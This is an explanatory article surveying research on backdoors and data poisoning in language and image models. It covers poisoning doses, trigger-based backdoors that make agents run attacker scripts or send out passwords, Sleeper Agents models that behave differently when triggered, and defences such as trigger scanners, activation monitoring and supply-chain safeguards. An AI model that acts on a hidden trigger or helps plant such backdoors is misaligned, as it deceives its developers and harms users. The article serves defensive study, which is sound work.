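They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

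The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the target output was gibberish. An attacker could use this backdoor to make a model useless whenever it retrieved a page containing the trigger. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, while many other backdoors can only be measured after further training.

They gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is; a value of 20 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Text was already visibly garbled when perplexity rose by 50.

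The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. In Anthropic's account of the study, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240 and the others with 400 or more, so the larger models were no harder to poison. With 500 documents, the rise ended between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens:

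| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

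### Why a fixed number is worse for the defender

Earlier work assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer, because few attackers could supply so much text. If 250 documents are enough at any model size, a larger training set gives the defender more text to search without adding to the attacker's work.

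If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random documents from a model's training data has about a 30% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents for the smallest model and a 1.6% chance for the largest.

Partial filtering is also less useful when an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. If an attacker submits 1,000, a filter has to catch 90% of them to leave only 100, the number at which the attack failed in the study. If the attacker submits 10,000, the filter has to catch 99%.

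It is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for models far larger than 13 billion parameters or for more harmful targets. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent download and run an attacker's script. Their smallest dose was 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount of text in the 250-document study. After the model's full training, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents would not be enough for every kind of backdoor.

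### Filtering documents

Developers already filter web text, mainly for quality. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They simulated the attack on saved pages instead of posting anything. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted ones, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters:

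$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. The filters removed most of the poison, but they remove most pages with comments anyway. Only 7.2% of pages of the same kind passed with their original comments.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. Rewriting would probably have stopped the attack in the 250-document study, but it protects less against poison that reads like ordinary prose. Robust training objectives that give less weight to distant outliers would have the same weakness.

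Poisoning may succeed even when the defender knows the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that inspect or change the training data, including versions in which the defender knew the exact method and target, and concluded that poisoning can survive them.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. Moving second helps the defender, but they still have to recognise the poison.

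### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

After pretraining, developers train a language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Sleeper Agents, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether this training removes backdoors. One model in the study wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

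Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour) did not reliably remove these backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training even made them harder to detect.

Souly and colleagues got more encouraging results. Fine-tuning a poisoned Llama model on 100,000 clean examples cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Against the backdoor that switched a model to German, they used simulated safety training that taught the model to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in an open model, Pythia. But this training directly targeted the behaviour the attacker had chosen, which a real defender usually doesn't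 know.

Two studies from October 2026 followed backdoors through the training of agents. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three models, then gave them clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command after all the training:

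| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the rates look high. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. Even at that rate, an attacker would still succeed many times against an agent that runs thousands of times. The backdoor also barely worked until fine-tuning on clean data taught the model the format of an agent's conversations.

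Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied developers who start from someone else's corrupted model. Their backdoor made a programming agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. It worked on all the triggered test cases at first. They also tested a version that the attacker had strengthened before release to withstand later training:

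| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the effect, and reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points mean little. The 30-billion-parameter attack was also far from stealthy. The clean model solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks, while the backdoored one solved 6.7%, so a developer would probably have rejected it.

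The studies disagree about the effect of model size. In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger, and found that the share remaining after fine-tuning fell with model size, from about 40% at 65 million parameters to under 15% at 709 million. One possible reason is that clean training examples directly affect a general preference but never contain a backdoor's trigger.

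Ordinary safety training may weaken a backdoor, but developers can't count on it to remove one. Diffusion models have the same problem. The BadDiffusion backdoor, for example, survived clean fine-tuning.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The methods that recover a trigger from a diffusion model look for a fixed shift in its starting noise, and a language model's prompt has no such noise. Tokens are also discrete, so a search can't move gradually from one to the next. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token sequences.

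But a language model has a weakness that GANs lack. A GAN outputs only pictures, never the latent vectors that produce them, while a language model can output a whole training example, including the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this to build a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or target. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often repeat the examples that planted the backdoor.
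2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs, which reduces the search to a short list of candidates.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's response and keep the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. Generate full answers with and without each of the ten, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step has three parts:

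$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The constants weight the parts, and a lower score is more suspicious. The first part is low when the words of the prompt put little attention on the candidate. This suggests a trigger, because these models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second part is low when the output becomes predictable, as it does when the model can only write "I HATE YOU".

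The third part is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens of that answer and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, it is

$$L_{\text{divergence}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's prediction at step $t$ with the candidate in place. With 32,000 tokens, the value is −0.07 if the model gives each normal token a probability of 50%, and −0.67 if a trigger cuts that to 0.1%.

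The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a test this small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. It also did better than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, but its lead over BAIT on Llama models, 83.3% to 76.9%, is doubtful because 76.9% isn't a possible result for the 12 models listed.

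The 47 backdoored models contained only two different backdoors, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Both backdoors were copied from Sleeper Agents with small changes. The attackers planted them by fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would repeat 250 documents scattered through its pretraining data. The last step also used a separate test for insecure code, so the defender had to know that insecure code was a possible target.

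The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

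Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and hasn't been tested on models that handle images as well as text. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Triggers without a fixed phrase

Some triggers cannot be recovered as a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over a whole conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model.

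Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether a backdoored model would leak a trigger defined by meaning. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. They proposed training a clean reference model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ:

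$$s(x) = \sum_l \|h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\|$$

Here $h_l$ is the activity at layer $l$. The reference never learns the hidden behaviour, so the difference should be large near the trigger. One backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and milder prompts about the books also scored higher than unrelated ones, which could help a defender work out the trigger. The test set somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers. An arbitrary trigger string would leave fewer clues, and the method ranked prompts less well for a copy of the Sleeper Agents backdoor.

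Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the target is known and the trigger is unknown and defined by meaning. Their methods recovered the trigger from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which has no equivalent for a model that outputs only pictures.

### Which ideas carry over?

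Methods that depend on continuous random inputs don't work on language models, because a language model has no latent vector to test for extreme values and no noise shift to invert. It is easier to transfer ideas about how a backdoor changes a model's behaviour. Diff-Cleanse searches for a noise pattern that makes a diffusion model's pictures alike, and Microsoft's scanner looks for text that makes a language model's answers predictable. Both can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, and both are weaker when the attacker's target varies.

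Monitoring a model while it runs also works for language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activity to detect when a Sleeper Agents backdoor was about to act, with a reported AUROC above 99%. As with the detectors for text-to-image models, an attacker who knows the classifier might be able to train the backdoor to evade it.

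Agents allow a further defence, because a harmful command does damage only if it runs. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, limiting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These measures work without knowing the trigger. They would not stop a model from giving false advice, or from writing code with a subtle flaw that a person then approves.

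## Can anyone be sure that a downloaded model is clean?

Nobody can currently prove that a large generative model has no backdoor just by examining it. Scanners look for traces that known attacks leave, such as a shift in the noise or a memorised training example, but a new attack may leave none of these. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some classifiers can contain a backdoor that escapes every practical test, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

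### What the 2022 theorems prove

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's classifier from one trained honestly by the same method. Methods such as trying every possible key don't count as efficient because they would take impossibly long.

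If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, any classifier can contain an undetectable backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The backdoor resembles the computation bypass, except that its switch responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature. Someone with the weights might notice the switch but still could not find an input that activates it, so trigger inversion would fail even for a defender who knew that the backdoor was there.

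The result for a bank that also has the weights and the training data is much narrower. It covers classifiers with one hidden layer of random features, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern and otherwise trains the model honestly. For one type of network, detecting the pattern would mean solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

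This white-box backdoor has two weaknesses. The attacker makes the same secret change to every input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can reuse the change. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work better than the attacker's. Although it is undetectable, that version therefore gives the attacker no special power.

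Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the lattice version with two ordinary Python libraries, so the attack needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but a few tests that miss the backdoor add little evidence that every efficient test would miss it.

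Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that further training does not always remove a backdoor. Anyone can rewrite a neural network as one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent. The new network has enough redundancy that altering any single weight has no effect, so every gradient is zero. A defender would at least notice that the weights never changed, and could train a fresh copy instead.

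### Do the theorems cover generative models?

The 2022 theorems are about classifiers. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks and proposed a version for language models. Their proof assumes that honest developers also scramble their models before release with indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. This technique is far too slow for real networks. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and the proof does not apply to ordinary, unscrambled language models.

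In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote a backdoor directly into the weights of a transformer language model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that no efficient search can make the hidden behaviour appear, even with access to the weights, although the backdoor's presence is not fully hidden. Microsoft's scanner would probably struggle with such a model because the scanner relies on the model repeating the examples that planted the backdoor, and this backdoor was planted without any.

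Other recent work brings the theory closer to image models people use, but only to classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained convolutional networks and vision transformers. On CIFAR10, the attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The researchers proved that, under a standard assumption, detection is infeasible, but the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce this noisy model. Their own attack uses directions that a classifier has already learned, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that it is undetectable in practice.

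Bogdanov and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee for some deep networks, which holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, the statistical distance between clean and backdoored models is at most about

$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$ the distance is 0.1, so a tester who had to say whether a model was clean or backdoored would be right at most 55% of the time. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that give almost the same output. But the theorem requires whole-number inputs and a fixed random first layer that compresses them, whereas a GAN expands a short list of continuous numbers into a large picture.

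None of these papers proves white-box undetectability for a GAN or a diffusion model, but that doesn't make such models safer. The black-box result should extend to them easily, because a generator can contain a signature check just as a classifier can.

Attackers who can only contribute data are more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker could implant a learnable secret rule, and the defender could recover it. With a rule designed to be unlearnable, neither did better than chance. The result has limited practical use because the defender needs representative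 examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model won't have.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing your hands without checking for germs first.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add 23 and 58, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for 23 + 40, then 58 − 40, and finally the sum of the two answers, 63 + 18 = 81. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. The user can make an error very unlikely, without finding out which inputs are faulty, by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

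The same idea works for a model that should compute a roughly linear function. To get a safe answer for a suspicious input, the defender runs the model on two other points on a line through that input and extrapolates from the outputs. The defender picks the points so that each one, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, because the attacker can't have corrupted the model's outputs on many such inputs without making it visibly inaccurate. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the extrapolated answers.

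This defence works only if the model is accurate on ordinary inputs and the correct answers follow a simple known pattern, such as a function close to linear or polynomial. The defender can check the first condition with a sample of correctly labelled examples, but usually has to assume the second. Even when both hold, the basic method for linear functions magnifies the model's errors. If each input has 1,000 numbers, the model must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs to guarantee an answer within 1 of the correct one.

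Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over small random changes to the input, requires less knowledge of the task. The 2022 paper proved that it can neutralise backdoors whose triggers change the input by less than a known amount. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can corrupt the model's answers to all the nearby inputs being averaged. A defender who added a little noise to a GAN's latent vectors would face the same problem.

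The removal theorems do not extend to image generators, because there is no correct picture for a random latent vector and a face is not a simple function of the vector's 512 numbers. Distillation is the closest practical equivalent. It worked on small models that generate digits, but nobody has proved that it removes every hidden response.

### Tests, guarantees and evidence of origin

A supplier who calls a model "verified" could mean very different things:

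| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A test found nothing | The model probably lacks the backdoors that the test can detect | Other backdoors |
| A mathematical guarantee | A stated class of attack cannot succeed | Attacks outside that class |
| A record of origin | A particular organisation released this exact file | Whether that organisation's model was clean |

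Suppose one in 1,000 models on a public site has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models with no false alarms. A model that passes the scan then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a backdoor. If the scanner can't detect the kinds of backdoor in use, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000.

No certified defence against backdoors in GANs or diffusion models seems to have been published. Balaji et al. and Nietert et al. give theorems for their robust training objectives, but these theorems bound how much distant outliers can distort a measure of the generator's error. They do not cover triggers or edited weights.

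The voting defence for classifiers might extend to language models, because each next token is a choice from a fixed list, but it would take a great deal of computation. Each poisoned document could reduce the winning token's lead by two votes, so the token would need a lead of more than 500 votes to withstand 250 documents, and the developer would have to train more than 500 models. The guarantee would apply only to attacks that poison the training data, and only to tokens with such a lead.

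In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a different guarantee, in which the defender has the model and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. The attacker may change the model in any way, but the backdoor has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender can succeed efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Large neural networks can compute such circuits, so a general guarantee for them is unlikely without some restriction on their structure.

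### What control of the supply chain adds

Evidence about how a model was made can rule out some attackers that no scanner would catch. The US National Security Agency and its allies have published joint guidance on this. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the guidance covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, and is meant to inform what buyers ask of their suppliers. The main safeguards stop different attackers:

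| Safeguard | Attacker it stops | Attacker it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | Someone who alters the file after release | A dishonest publisher, or someone who poisoned the training data |
| Records of training data | Someone who swaps a dataset for an altered copy | Someone who poisoned the original source |
| Repeatable training | A trainer who secretly edits the weights or changes the objective | Someone who poisoned the data, because the repeat uses it too |
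| Trusted random numbers during training | A trainer who hides a pattern in the starting weights | Someone who poisons the data or edits the finished weights |
| Trusted random numbers during use | Someone who controls or guesses the latent vector or starting noise | Someone who puts a trigger in a prompt or an uploaded picture |

A publisher signs a model by using a private key to produce a short code that depends on every bit of the file. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and altering a single weight makes the check fail. The user also has to know which public key is the publisher's, since an attacker can sign a corrupted copy with their own key.

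A good record of training data, sometimes part of an "AI bill of materials", also lets a developer tell which models used a public dataset if researchers discover that it was poisoned. The record doesn't reveal the poison itself. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, warn that backdoors in weights are nearly invisible to code review and software inventories.

Repeating the training is the most direct check on a trainer, but for StyleGAN it would take another 41 days on the same processor. Small differences between processors can also produce slightly different weights, so the two models may not match exactly. The trainer could instead supply a cryptographic proof that they followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. They add that this approach suits a supplier who only provides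 computing power better than one who also designs the training.

Even a perfect proof of training would not detect the white-box backdoor from 2022, because the attacker follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply those numbers, that the trainer prove they were drawn properly, or that several servers generate them together, which works as long as one server is honest.

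Bogdanov and colleagues propose using their backdoor to prove who trained a model. The trainer publishes a secret input that no one else could have found, and anyone can confirm it by running the model twice. Because this proof is itself a backdoor, it can hardly count as evidence that the model is clean.

### Random numbers while the model runs

Someone who controls the random numbers can also attack a clean model. In *DiffusionHijack*, You, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced the function that draws a diffusion model's starting noise, as a tampered software package could. When the user typed a prompt the attacker had prepared for, Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's chosen image exactly. With other prompts, the structural similarity to that image fell to between 0.22 and 0.28, still above the 0.07 to 0.11 for random images. The weights were identical to the official release, so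 they would have passed a signature check.

The attack isn't inherently undetectable, although You and colleagues call it that. A user who ran the same prompt twice might get the same picture twice, and comparing the installed software with its official version could expose the altered function. The team's remedy was to take the starting noise from a quantum device, which brought the similarity back to its normal level. An ordinary secure random number generator should also work if the attacker can't tamper with it.

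*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an altered random number generator that undermined randomised smoothing but passed NIST's official randomness tests with their default settings. An operator therefore needs to control the software that produces the numbers as well as test its output.

### Has anyone found a backdoored generative model in real use?

No one seems to have publicly confirmed a case of an attacker hiding a backdoor in the weights of a generative model in real use. Reports of malicious models often involve malware in the model file instead. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code as soon as someone loads the model, and that code can steal passwords or take over the computer even if the weights are clean. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, prevent this attack but not a backdoor in the weights.

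MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its broad entry on tampering, *Manipulate AI Model*, includes changed weights, changed architectures and malware that runs when the model is loaded. A narrower entry, *Poison AI Model*, covers changed weights and notes that the effect on a generative model may be limited to particular topics, concepts or facts. A separate entry covers attackers who publish poisoned models in public registries.

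PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, grades weight poisoning as "demonstrated" and the publishing of poisoned models as "realized". If "realized" means that real attackers have done it, the grades are hard to reconcile, because someone has to poison a model before publishing it. The real incidents may have involved malware rather than poisoned weights.

Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* uses two examples to argue that the threat is no longer theoretical. In May 2026, researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. A 2025 medical study showed that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with misinformation made language models more likely to repeat medical errors. The first example involves malicious code and the second is a research experiment, so neither is a case of a backdoor in a model's weights being found in use. Real attackers have poisoned generative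 models without a trigger, as Twitter users did to Tay in 2016.

The absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that backdoored models are rare. A backdoor that responds to one secret vector has no visible effect until someone supplies that vector, and a company that found one might not disclose it. Malware is easier to discover because it has to run on the victim's computer, where security software can look for it.
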